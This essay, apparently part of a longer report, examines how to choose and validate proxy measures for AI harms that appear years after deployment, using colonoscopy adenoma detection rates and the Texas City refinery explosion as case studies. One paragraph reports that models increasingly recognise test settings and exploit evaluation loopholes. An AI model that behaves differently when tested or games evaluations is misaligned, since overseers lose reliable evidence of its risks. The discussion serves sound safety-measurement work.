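# Choosing, validating and protecting proxy safety measures for AI harms that appear years after deployment

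## Delayed harm, stand-in measures and the case of colonoscopy

A proxy measure is something people can measure now in place of the true outcome, which they cannot measure in time. Latency is the time between an exposure and when the harm becomes observable. When latency is long, a decision-maker who waits for the true outcome decides after the harm has happened, so medicine, engineering and regulation all rely heavily on proxies.

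The problem is awkward in artificial intelligence because the products are short-lived. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after the date in the model's full name. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its running list of retirements, developers had two months' notice. Suppose that such a model did lasting damage to some of its users, and that the damage took three years to show. By the time anyone could count the cases, the model would have been out of service for nearly two years, and the users would have moved on to a successor whose track record was just as short.

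The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. One harm that may emerge slowly is the loss of mental skills. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the report discusses "cognitive offloading", the habit of handing mental work to a machine, and notes that research points to possible long-term effects on how people build and keep cognitive skills. Nobody can observe long-term effects in the weeks before a release, so developers rely on evals, which are tests of an AI system run before or outside normal use, and treat the scores as proxies for what will happen later.

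Whether a given proxy deserves that trust is a question that doctors who perform colonoscopies have worked on for more than twenty years.

### What a colonoscopy is for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible lighted tube with a lens through the anus to inspect the lining of the rectum and the whole colon. The tube also carries a tool for removing tissue, so the doctor can take out an abnormal growth during the exam. Most bowel cancers begin as such a growth, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Screening Tests to Detect Colorectal Cancer and Polyps*. Raised growths, or polyps, are common after the age of 50. Most never turn into cancer, but one type, the adenoma, is more likely to. Experts recommend a screening colonoscopy every ten years for people at average risk.

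The examination therefore prevents cancers as well as finding them, and a poor examination does harm by missing adenomas, which stay in place while the patient goes home with a clean result and no appointment for a decade. A polyp can take as many as 10 to 15 years to become cancer, according to the American Cancer Society's *Can Colorectal Polyps and Cancer Be Found Early?* The delay depends heavily on size. The statistical model in *A case–cohort study for the disease natural history of adenoma–carcinoma* gives an average of 26 years for the tiniest adenomas, 8 for small ones and 5 for large ones, assuming that every cancer starts as an adenoma. If some cancers arise directly from normal tissue, the model gives 48, 17 and 16 years. So even here the latency is uncertain by a factor of two or three, though all of these estimates are at least several years.

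A post-colonoscopy cancer, which many papers call an "interval cancer", is a bowel cancer diagnosed after a colonoscopy that did not find it. *Characteristics of Interval Colorectal Cancer* (Shanahan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2022) notes that the evidence suggests most of these cancers grow from lesions the doctor missed. *Quality indicators for colonoscopy* (2015), the guidance of two US specialist societies, also lists as causes adenomas that the doctor only partly removed and tumours that grow at unusual rates.

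### How to calculate the adenoma detection rate

The adenoma detection rate, or ADR, is the percentage of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma that a pathologist confirms. The rules on which examinations count have changed. *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Rex, 2024) summarises the current US rule, which counts colonoscopies in patients aged 45 or older, whether they came for screening, for follow-up of earlier growths or because of symptoms. The main exclusions are patients with a positive stool test or other positive screening test, inflammatory bowel disease or an inherited cancer syndrome, and those who came for treatment of a known growth.

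A hypothetical doctor performs 500 colonoscopies in a year. Of these patients, 25 are under 45, 55 came because of a positive stool test, and 20 have one of the excluded conditions or a known growth to treat. Excluding them leaves 400. The doctor removes at least one polyp from 200 of the remaining patients and sends it to the laboratory, and the pathologist identifies at least one adenoma in 152 of those 200. The ADR is 152 divided by 400, or 38%, which is above the current US minimum of 35%.

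The calculation treats a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with six, and it treats the 48 patients whose polyps were of other kinds as though the doctor had found nothing. The result also varies by chance. A doctor whose long-run rate is 38% will score between 33% and 43% on 400 examinations in about nineteen years out of twenty. One year at 38% therefore does not prove that the doctor is above the minimum, but it is enough to distinguish the doctor from a colleague at 15%.

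### Where the measure came from

Colonoscopes went on sale around 1970, but hardly anyone noticed until the mid to late 1990s that some doctors used them much better than others. Rex (2023), in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, attributes this delay to doctors being unaware of the polyps they miss, so that a very poor examiner can sincerely believe he is an excellent one. Patients don't correct him, because they feel nothing for years.

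Researchers addressed this by examining the same person twice. In *Colonoscopic miss rates of adenomas determined by back-to-back colonoscopies* (1997), 183 patients had two colonoscopies in a row on the same day. The investigators randomly assigned them to have the second from the same or a different doctor, and in the same or a different bodily position. The miss rate in such a study is the share of all the adenomas found that were detected only by the second colonoscopy. If the first finds 76 and the second finds another 24, the miss rate is 24%.

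The overall miss rate was 24%. It fell with size, from 27% for adenomas of 5 millimetres or less to 13% for those between 6 and 9 millimetres and 6% for those of a centimetre or more. Practically every doctor in the study missed a significant share of the small ones. Individual doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%, which Rex singles out as the most important result for the later history. Patients in whom the first examination had found two or more adenomas were also more likely to have another found at the second, so a doctor who has just found something has good reason to keep looking.

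These figures are, if anything, too low, because they exclude growths that both examinations missed. *One in three adenomas could be missed by white-light colonoscopy* is a later systematic review of studies with paired examinations, and its title gives its estimate.

Examining patients twice is the most direct way to see what a doctor misses, but no clinic can give every patient two colonoscopies to grade its staff. Rex, Bond and colleagues (2002) proposed a more practical measure, the ADR, in *Quality in the technical performance of colonoscopy*, written for the US Multi-Society Task Force on Colorectal Cancer. It was part of the first comprehensive set of quality indicators for the procedure. They set the target at 20% overall (25% for men and 15% for women), just below the average found in screening studies. They reasoned that the worst performers did the most damage and that nearly everyone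 would have failed a higher target. Rex later described that reasoning as unproven at the time.

The task force also recommended that doctors spend an average of at least 6 to 10 minutes withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the looking. That advice was based on even less evidence. It came from the habits of two doctors in the 1997 study, who had the lowest miss rates and spent about 8 minutes on a normal colon.

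*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) provided better evidence on time. It covered 15 months of work by 12 experienced gastroenterologists at a private practice in Rockford, Illinois, including 2,053 screening examinations of people who had never had a colonoscopy before. The share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma ranged from 9.4% to 32.7%. Average withdrawal times, in examinations where the doctor removed nothing, ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged 6 minutes or more found growths in 28.3% of their patients and advanced growths in 6.4%, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for the quicker doctors.

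That is a large gap for colleagues in the same practice, but it is a correlation among twelve people, and a careful doctor may be both slow and observant without the slowness improving detection. Withdrawal time was also a proxy for another proxy. It correlated with adenoma detection, which was in turn supposed to correlate with fewer cancers. The investigators wrote that the effect on cancer prevention was unknown and called their study preliminary. In the same year, a new US task force nevertheless set the minimum withdrawal time at 6 minutes and limited the ADR to first-time screening examinations. By then doctors had worked with an official ADR target for four years, and it was another four before anyone published a check of the measure against actual cancers.

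### Counting cancers that come late

It would seem simpler to count each doctor's post-colonoscopy cancers and leave adenomas out of it. *Quality indicators for colonoscopy* states a preference for outcomes of that kind, and then gives the reasons for settling for less: they require a great deal of data and long follow-up, and other factors can distort them. (The same document offers the ADR as an example of a measure of process, and some pages later labels it an outcome. This is probably a slip, but one that comes easily once a proxy has been in use for a decade.)

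Researchers use person-years to measure delayed harm. A person-year is one person followed for one year, so ten people followed for one year each make ten person-years, as do two people followed for five years each. With this unit, researchers can pool patients followed for different lengths of time. Follow-up times vary in practice because some people move away, die, or had their examination only recently.

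*Quality indicators for colonoscopy* reports that, in one large group of patients, those whose doctors had ADRs in the lowest fifth developed 9.8 post-colonoscopy cancers per 10,000 person-years, compared with 4.8 for patients whose doctors were in the highest fifth. Dividing the highest fifth's rate by the lowest fifth's gives 0.49. A hazard ratio likewise divides the rate of an outcome in one group by the rate in another, so a value below 1 means less harm in the first group. After statistical adjustment, the hazard ratio here was 0.52, or roughly half the rate. The ratio alone does not show how common the harm is. Here, half the rate means five fewer cancers for every 10,000 people followed for a year.

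Suppose the invented doctor's 400 eligible patients are all followed for ten years, giving 4,000 person-years. At the rates just given, a doctor from the best fifth should expect about two cancers among them and a doctor from the worst fifth about four. These numbers are so small that chance can easily hide the difference in skill. If the cancers fall at random around those averages, about one in ten doctors in the worst fifth would see one cancer or none, and about one in eight in the best fifth would see four or more. A clinic that followed one year's patients for a decade would still be unable to tell reliably which kind of doctor it had. Rex makes the same objection more generally, arguing that the margin of error is too wide for doctors who do few procedures, and that an underperformer could go on for several years or more before anyone could tell from the figures.

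Pooling results across many doctors makes the statistics much more reliable, provided that somebody knows which patients fell ill. A registry supplies this information. It is a lasting record of all the cases of an outcome in a population, which researchers can link to earlier exposures. They match a list of examinations, with patient, doctor and date, against the registry's list of cancers. Without the registry, the count would omit a patient who moved to another city and was diagnosed there six years later, and the doctor who missed the growth would look better as a result.

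### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Colonoscopy has most of what one would want in a test case for stand-in measures. The harm appears years after the examination. Doctors' results on the early measure vary widely, with ADRs from 7.4% to 52.5% in the large group just mentioned. Calculating an ADR takes little beyond the clerical work of matching examination reports to pathology results, and researchers could eventually check the measure against cancer records.

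Colonoscopy differs from AI in two ways that weaken the comparison. First, the biology is stable and well understood, though with gaps. An adenoma turns into a cancer by accumulating genetic mutations, just as it did in 1997, so a link between detection and cancer that researchers establish in one decade has a fair chance of holding in the next. The ADR leaves out a different family of growths, the serrated lesions, which are often flat and easy to miss. Jain, Javier and colleagues (2026), in *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, attribute 20% to 30% of bowel cancers without a hereditary cause to these lesions. But doctors know about them and can measure their detection separately. For most of the slow harms that people fear from AI, nobody has established how an early sign leads to the damage in comparable detail, and the systems change from one release to the next.

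The other difference is that an AI system can respond to being tested. Doctors also respond to being watched. Rex describes a study in which researchers filmed colonoscopies secretly at first and then told the doctors, who inspected the bowel more carefully once they knew. But filming doesn't change the adenoma they are looking for, whereas an AI model is itself being examined and may behave differently when it is tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could release a system without detecting a dangerous capability.

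## Define the harm, its delay and how it will be counted

The first task is to write a definition of the harm that names the true outcome, the people exposed, the time window in which a case counts, and a rule for assigning each case to a cause. These details can greatly change the measured rate of harm. Rutter, Beintaris and colleagues (2018), in *World Endoscopy Organization Consensus Statements on Post-Colonoscopy and Post-Imaging Colorectal Cancer*, note that a single set of English data gave post-colonoscopy cancer rates from 2.5% to 7.7%, depending on the method of calculation.

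### How colonoscopy fixed its window

The best-known definition comes from *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), a study of patients of a large Californian health care organisation. The true outcome was an adenocarcinoma, the usual type of bowel cancer. The people exposed were patients aged 50 or over who had a colonoscopy between 1998 and 2010. The study counted cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination, and attributed each one to the doctor who performed the patient's most recent colonoscopy.

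Starting the count at six months allows for examinations that take more than one attempt. If the bowel is poorly cleaned, the doctor schedules a repeat, and sometimes a biopsy fails to confirm a cancer that surgery then finds. Rutter and colleagues recommend the same grace period so that such delays don't count as misses. The drawback is that a few cancers that the first examination missed and a second one caught soon afterwards are counted as successes.

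The window closes at ten years, when the next screening colonoscopy is due. Corley and colleagues followed most patients for much less time than that. Half had under three years of follow-up, because they had left the organisation or had their colonoscopy late in the study. The median delay to a cancer was 39 months, but the investigators expected late cancers would have made up a larger share if they had followed everyone for the full ten years.

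The last-examiner rule is simple and always assigns a case to exactly one doctor. Suppose doctor A misses an adenoma in 2001, doctor B misses the same one in 2006, and the patient has cancer in 2008. The rule counts the case against B and not A. That is defensible because B had the last chance to prevent the cancer, but it only decides who answers for the case, not who caused it. Rutter and colleagues recommend a method for comparing clinics that works the same way. For each cancer, it counts only the last clear examination before diagnosis as a false negative and relabels any earlier one as a true negative.

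### Cancers that appear after four years

Doctors also wanted to distinguish late cancers that reflected a poor examination from those that had started after it. Rutter and colleagues suggested labelling a cancer "likely new" if the patient's last colonoscopy was more than four years earlier. They called the cut-off arbitrary, and it fits badly with a model they cite, which estimates that normal bowel lining takes an average of between 10.6 and 25.8 years to become cancer. On those figures, most cancers that doctors find in year five had already begun as some kind of growth by the day of the examination. The panel chose four years partly because post-colonoscopy cancers may develop faster than others.

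A Dutch study presented in 2026 tested the belief that late cancers are all new growths. Doctors cannot miss a growth that does not exist yet, so if the belief were true, the patients of good and poor doctors should develop late cancers at the same rate.

GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (2026) describes a study by Nanette van Roermund of Amsterdam University Medical Center and her colleagues. They linked 420,356 colonoscopies from the Dutch screening programme, performed by 521 doctors between 2014 and 2023, to the national pathology database up to March 2025. The median adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 61.3%, far above American figures, because the programme offers colonoscopies to people with a positive stool test. The main analysis included only the 188,730 people whose doctor had told them to return to screening in ten years, so that extra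 check-ups would not distort the comparison. The researchers counted cancers from four years after the colonoscopy onward.

They found 138, or 4.35 per 10,000 person-years. Each additional percentage point of a doctor's ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk (hazard ratio 0.97). The researchers also split the doctors into five groups by ADR. Compared with patients whose doctors were in the top group (ADRs above 66.8%), patients whose doctors were in the other four had hazard ratios of 3.30, 2.52, 3.16 and 2.78, in order from the lowest ADRs to the highest.

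About 60% of these late cancers would not have occurred had every doctor matched the top group, assuming that the five groups had equal follow-up and that the examination explains the difference. This estimate is fragile because the ratios do not fall steadily as ADR rises, and all four comparisons depend on the top group's cancers, which would have numbered only about eleven with equal follow-up. The study also lacked molecular data on the tumours, which might have shown how they arose.

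Other results, however, point the same way. Corley and colleagues had already found that patients of doctors with the highest ADRs had fewer cancers three or more years after colonoscopy than patients of doctors with the lowest. The hazard ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.40 for earlier cancers. *Rethinking Post-colonoscopy Colorectal Cancer Risk*, an earlier Dutch analysis of 239,217 people, found a 6% reduction in cancers within three years for each point of ADR, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Endoscopist skill found to predict short-term post-colonoscopy cancer*. One would expect the link to weaken with time but not disappear if late cancers are a mixture of missed growths and new ones.

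The Dutch researchers found 171 cancers among people with at least eight years of follow-up. Of these, 19% appeared in the first two and a half years, 30% between two and a half and five years, 36% between five and seven and a half, and 15% between seven and a half and ten. The last figure is probably too low, because some of these people had not yet reached ten years. Rutter and colleagues recommend that all clinics report a three-year rate, which keeps the figures current, but in this group a three-year count would have included only about a quarter of the cancers. Anyone who treated the four-year rule as a biological fact would have excused many of the rest.

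### Why harm from AI appears late

Nobody has agreed on a comparable window for any AI harm, and a single window would not suit all of them. These harms are delayed for at least four reasons.

**Damage can build slowly.** Loss of unaided skill is the best-documented example. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months. They compared how each student's results changed after starting to use AI with how results changed over the same period among students who never started. Six months after starting, students' homework scores were up 18% and their monthly closed-book exam scores were down 20%. The losses on university and high-school entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, 18% and 24% respectively. These estimates assume that, without AI, both groups' results would have changed by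 the same amount, which is hard to be sure of when about 80% of students took up the tools.

The delay depends on which outcome counts as the harm. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes of help did worse on their own, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. The delay is about 15 minutes if the harm is worse performance on the next problem, but two years if it is a worse entrance exam result. The evidence in medicine is thinner. In one colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell after AI assistance was introduced, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt that they had lost skill.

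Slow harms are also hard to divide into cases. The OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, records the academic decline of thousands of Chinese students as one event. A tally of incidents would give it the same weight as one bad chatbot answer. A registry can't rely on complaints either. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that people may not notice long-term emotional harms, such as shifts in their expectations and judgement, as they happen.

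**Damage can occur long before anyone discovers it**, as with flaws in AI-written code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 changes that AI coding tools had made to public software projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code just before and just after each change to find new problems on the altered lines, then looked for those problems in the latest version of the project. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. Among those more than nine months old, 22.8% were, so the problems were not disappearing with age alone.

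Most of these problems were untidy code that only makes later maintenance harder, and under 5% concerned security. Even a security flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, which can take a very long time. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how a team working with AI models found a flaw that had sat in a widely used programming language for two decades. The delay depends on how hard people look. If AI makes the search easier, the number of known flaws will jump even if code gets no worse, and a registry that recorded only the date of discovery would give a misleading trend.

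**When a harm is rare, measuring its rate can take a long time even if each case happens immediately.** *LLM Harms* (2025) gives the example of a patient who acts within seconds on a medical instruction that a chatbot made up. Suppose such advice kills one user in a million per year. A trial with 10,000 users for three months gives 2,500 person-years and will almost certainly see no deaths. By a standard rule of thumb, if no cases occur in N person-years, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. For this trial, that limit is 1.2 per thousand per year, which is 1,200 times the actual rate. A service with ten million regular users would accumulate three million person-years in under four months, which shortens the delay but exposes all ten million to the risk, with three deaths expected in that time.

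**Misuse can occur years after a model's release.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy. Three years later, somebody could combine that copy with newer software to commit fraud that was impractical at the time of release. Testing the model cannot reveal how long this will take, because the delay depends on what criminals want and on tools that do not exist yet. A developer can stop new cases by retiring a model that runs only on its own computers, but downloaded copies have no end date, so any period for counting their harms has to be set by convention.

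### Catastrophes that nobody can count in time

No registry can validate a proxy against an irreversible catastrophe, whether or not the harm is delayed. Examples include an engineered pandemic and the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Validation needs many cases, spread over good and bad values of the proxy. Corley and colleagues had 712 cancers, but the first catastrophe would already be the loss that the proxy was supposed to prevent.

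Four years without such an event is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the 3/N rule, it excludes only rates above about three every four years, and only if the risk stayed constant while the models changed. Researchers can check a proxy against smaller incidents, such as a model evading a restriction without doing serious damage. But they then have to assume that whatever predicts the small incidents also predicts the large one, and they cannot test that assumption until the large one happens.

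The boundary between sudden and accumulating harms is not always sharp. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) separates sudden catastrophes from harms that accumulate through daily use, but adds that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. A registry can measure the accumulation, but a proxy for the catastrophe has to rest on an argument about mechanisms.

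### How many cases are enough

Even when a harm can be counted, one year's patients produce too few cases to judge a doctor by, and three years' patients are not much better. A doctor who performs 300 colonoscopies a year for three years has 900 patients, and if a registry follows each of them for five years, that gives 4,500 person-years. At the rates already given for the worst and best fifths of doctors (9.8 and 4.8 per 10,000 person-years, from Corley and colleagues), we would expect 4.4 cancers among a poor doctor's patients and 2.2 among a good doctor's.

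If a clinic investigated every doctor with six or more cancers, it would wrongly flag about one good doctor in forty and catch only 28% of the poor ones. Lowering the limit to five would raise the share of good doctors flagged to about 7%. The clinic would also have waited eight years from the first examination, and the doctor would have examined another 1,500 people during the last five of those years.

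To catch four in five poor doctors while wrongly flagging at most one in twenty good ones, the clinic would need about 17,500 person-years of follow-up for each doctor. If each patient is followed for five years, that means nearly twelve years of examinations and then five more years of waiting. Rutter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different measure, the share of all bowel cancers that colonoscopy missed. Detecting a rate twice the average takes 2,767 colonoscopies, or nine years of this doctor's work, and detecting a rate 1.5 times the average takes 9,967, or 33 years. They therefore recommend publishing cancer rates for whole clinics rather than individual doctors.

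The ADR is much quicker. Suppose all 300 of a year's examinations qualify, and compare a doctor whose true ADR is 20% with one at 35%. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is about 2.3 percentage points for the first doctor and 2.8 for the second. The standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the 15-point gap is more than four times as large as chance would typically produce, and one year is enough to tell the two doctors apart. The example slightly understates the ADR's advantage, because the median rates in the worst and best fifths were further apart, at 16.6% and 38.9%.

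Smaller differences between doctors take longer to detect. MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, calculated how often a comparison would detect a real gap between adenoma detection rates (ADRs) of 26% and 36%. It would do so 20% of the time with 50 examinations per doctor, 61% with 200 and 94% with 500. So the ADR can identify a poor doctor within a year but cannot reliably rank colleagues of similar ability.

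A popular AI product can gather enough data to detect rare harms within months, but having more users does not shorten the wait for delayed ones. A service with a million users collects 17,500 person-years in less than a week. But person-years are interchangeable only if the risk is the same in the first week as in the third year. A million people followed for a week and 6,400 people followed for three years give roughly the same total, but only the smaller group could reveal a harm that takes two years to appear.

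### Which system gets the case

Large numbers of users also do not help if nobody can tell which system a case should be attributed to. A colonoscopy is done by one doctor on a known date, whereas someone who uses AI for three years may spend 14 months with one model, 14 with its successor and 8 with a third, often while also using a rival's product. If that person loses some skill, a last-examiner rule would attribute the loss to the third model even if most of the damage happened earlier. Assigning the case to the first model would attribute none of the loss to its successors. Dividing the case by time would give shares of 39%, 39% and 22%, but this assumes that every month did equal harm.

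Strömberg and colleagues avoided the choice by defining exposure as a student's first use of any generative AI tool. That suits their question, since the students used Doubao, DeepSeek and several others, but the results cannot show whether one tool is worse than another or whether newer versions do less damage. Strömberg and colleagues found that the effect of five months' use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025. They suggest that students or teachers were adapting, but the tools were also changing, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it pools the tools.

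An apparent harm can also be a reason for using the AI system. Li and colleagues observe that if someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that harms can also arise from the interaction of models, markets and business incentives, without being traceable to any one component.

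Software should be the easiest case, because programmers' tools keep a history of every change. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* gives an explicit rule for attributing a security flaw to an AI coding tool. The tracker starts from the fix, traces back to the change that introduced the flaw, checks that change for the signature of an AI tool, and then uses language models to verify that the change caused the flaw. By March 24, 2026, it had scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 flaws to AI, according to Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*.

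That is fewer than two in a thousand, but only 24% of the advisories came with a repair to start from, and many AI tools leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the confirmed cases were a lower bound and that the true total was probably five to ten times what the tracker detects. One project that appeared to have been written largely with AI had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confidently link only about 20 of them to an AI tool. Liu and colleagues likewise included only changes that carried a tool's signature, and they pooled all versions of each tool under one name.

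In these circumstances, it makes sense to attribute cases at the level where the records can support a comparison, and to choose that level before seeing the results. For homework, a workable definition of the harm might be a fall of at least 10% in closed-book exam scores, relative to similar students who do not use AI. It would cover students aged 12 to 18 who use any general-purpose assistant for homework at least weekly, include falls that appear between six months and three years after they start, and attribute cases to assistants as a class. A school authority could act on this count, but a developer could use it to show that its own model was safer than a competitor's only if somebody had also recorded which model each student was using, and when.

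## Choose the measure

Once developers and regulators have defined the harm, they need a proxy they can measure in the years before it appears. A good proxy is close to the harm, quick, precise, cheap to collect and hard to manipulate. No measure has all of these qualities, because improving one usually worsens another.

A measure is close to the harm if few causal steps separate it from the true outcome. The link between them can break at each step, but the events nearest to a harm are usually rare and late. A quick measure has to rely on early signs, most of which never lead to harm, just as most adenomas never become cancer. A precise measure needs frequent events, which tend to be mild. A measure resists manipulation if people cannot improve their score without also reducing the harm. That usually takes an independent record or a second opinion, which adds to the cost.

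A measure that does badly enough on any one of the five qualities is useless, so it would be a mistake to choose the candidate with the best average rating.

### Seven ways to grade a colonoscopy

Rex lists seven measures of how well a doctor finds adenomas, from the most to the least directly related to preventing cancer. An advanced adenoma is large or looks closer to cancer under the microscope.

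| Measure | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Post-colonoscopy cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy that did not find them | Few cases per doctor and years of waiting |
| Advanced adenoma miss rate | Share of advanced adenomas that only a second examination finds | Every patient needs two colonoscopies |
| Adenoma miss rate | The same for all adenomas | Every patient needs two colonoscopies |
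| Advanced adenoma detection rate | Patients with at least one advanced adenoma | Doctors judge size differently and pathologists disagree on features |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | Average number of adenomas found | The laboratory must confirm every growth |
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | Patients with at least one adenoma | Staff must match pathology results to examinations |
| Polyp detection rate | Patients with at least one polyp of any kind | Removing harmless polyps raises it |

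The order comes from reasoning about causes, and a measure high on the list can still predict cancer badly if people cannot take it reliably. Advanced adenomas matter most, which favours counting only them, but a doctor could then score better by recording 8-millimetre growths as 10 millimetres, without finding anything more. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) counts every adenoma, so it only requires pathologists to tell adenomas from the other main class of polyps, which they do much more consistently.

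The strongest alternative to the ADR is the number of adenomas per colonoscopy. It counts every adenoma, so a doctor who has found one still gains by searching the rest of the bowel carefully. However, it could encourage doctors to send each growth to the laboratory in a separate bottle, which would raise costs. Photographing each growth would avoid that, but some clinics cannot do it. Rex also finds it unclear how much better this count would predict cancer than the ADR does.

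The polyp detection rate is cheaper than the ADR because it needs no pathology, and in past records the two correlate well. But those records mostly describe doctors who had no reason to inflate the polyp count. The lower bowel has many tiny polyps that most doctors consider harmless, and a doctor who needed a better score could remove some of them. The ADR has loopholes too, though Rex found only one clear case of a doctor exploiting the most obvious one. The ADR became the standard because the measures above it were too slow, expensive or unreliable, and the polyp detection rate was too easy to raise.

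After choosing the ADR, specialists still had to decide which examinations to include. A doctor with a true ADR of 35% and 100 screening examinations has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Adding 200 examinations of other kinds reduces it to 2.8. But patients returning after earlier growths have rates 7 to 12 points higher than screening patients, while patients with symptoms usually have lower ones. Rex reports that these differences roughly cancel out for most doctors, but a doctor who mainly sees returning patients would still have an inflated rate.

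A small fraction of doctors find many adenomas but few serrated lesions, which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) does not count. Their patients have more post-colonoscopy cancers than expected from the doctors' ADRs. A second measure, for serrated lesions, could identify these doctors, but pathologists often disagree about which growths are the dangerous kind of serrated lesion, and in some centres they seem never to diagnose it.

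### The wrong measure at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger of such an accident. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP chief executive that the injury rate was the best ever. BP also tracked incidents in which material escaped from pipes and vessels, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but it did not use that number to manage the refinery.

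The injury rate was quick and cheap to collect, and injuries were common enough that their rate was steadier than the explosion rate. But injuries were not a step toward an explosion. Most workplace injuries come from accidents such as falls, and a site can prevent falls without repairing faulty gauges. An adenoma, in contrast, is an early stage of the disease the doctor is trying to prevent.

The low rate also affected decisions. A BP vice-president responsible for refining safety said that senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion found that managers paid more attention to personal safety because it counted for or against them while they held the job. The consequences of saving money on equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch".

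Closer measures were available. In the previous five years, the liquid in the same tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, but the operators had not reported it. The unit's vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, only two of which BP had investigated as safety incidents. BP also tracked the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time, which fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager in charge said the decline came after BP decided in 2003 to drop this figure from the bonus formula.

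The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, found that other companies also made the mistake of using injury rates to judge process safety. The federal workplace safety regulator likewise focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007).

Schools could make a similar mistake with AI. Homework scores are plentiful and are quick and cheap to collect, but in Strömberg and colleagues' study they rose while exam scores fell. A school that relied on homework scores would have concluded that its students were learning more.

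### Six kinds of AI measure

Measures of AI safety differ mainly in how much still has to happen before anyone comes to harm.

| Measure | What lies between it and the harm | Time to a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass rate | The failure must recur in real use and affect somebody | Hours or days | Developers can train models to pass the test |
| Refusal rate | Somebody must ask, get an answer and be able to use it | Hours or days | A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score |
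| Harmful behaviour in real traffic | The behaviour must affect the user or somebody else | Days or weeks after release | Usually only the developer has the data |
| Trial of what people can do with AI help | Somebody must attempt the real, harmful task | Months | The safe task may not resemble the dangerous one |
| Near-miss reports | The remaining safeguards must fail | Days after the event | People may not report their own failures |
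| Long follow-up of users | Little or nothing | Years | The model may be out of service by then |

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a common scoring rule, are the most familiar of these. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies still use them to decide on releases and governments use them in policy. They can be expensive to run. In 2022, one run of a large benchmark suite on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

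*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative. They found that 81% test only for risks the designers defined in advance, and only two benchmarks test for unforeseen dangers. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which counts mild and grave failures the same. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for where the lines fall. In addition, 68% test a model on single exchanges, which cannot reveal a harm that builds up over months of conversation.

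Their main objection is that benchmarks are proxies for other proxies. A designer turns a broad idea such as "safety" into a set of test prompts, then reduces the model's answers to a number. Each step can weaken the link to real harm. For example, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm to its users, because nobody has established how the two are related.

One way to shorten the chain is to account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose this formula:

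calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

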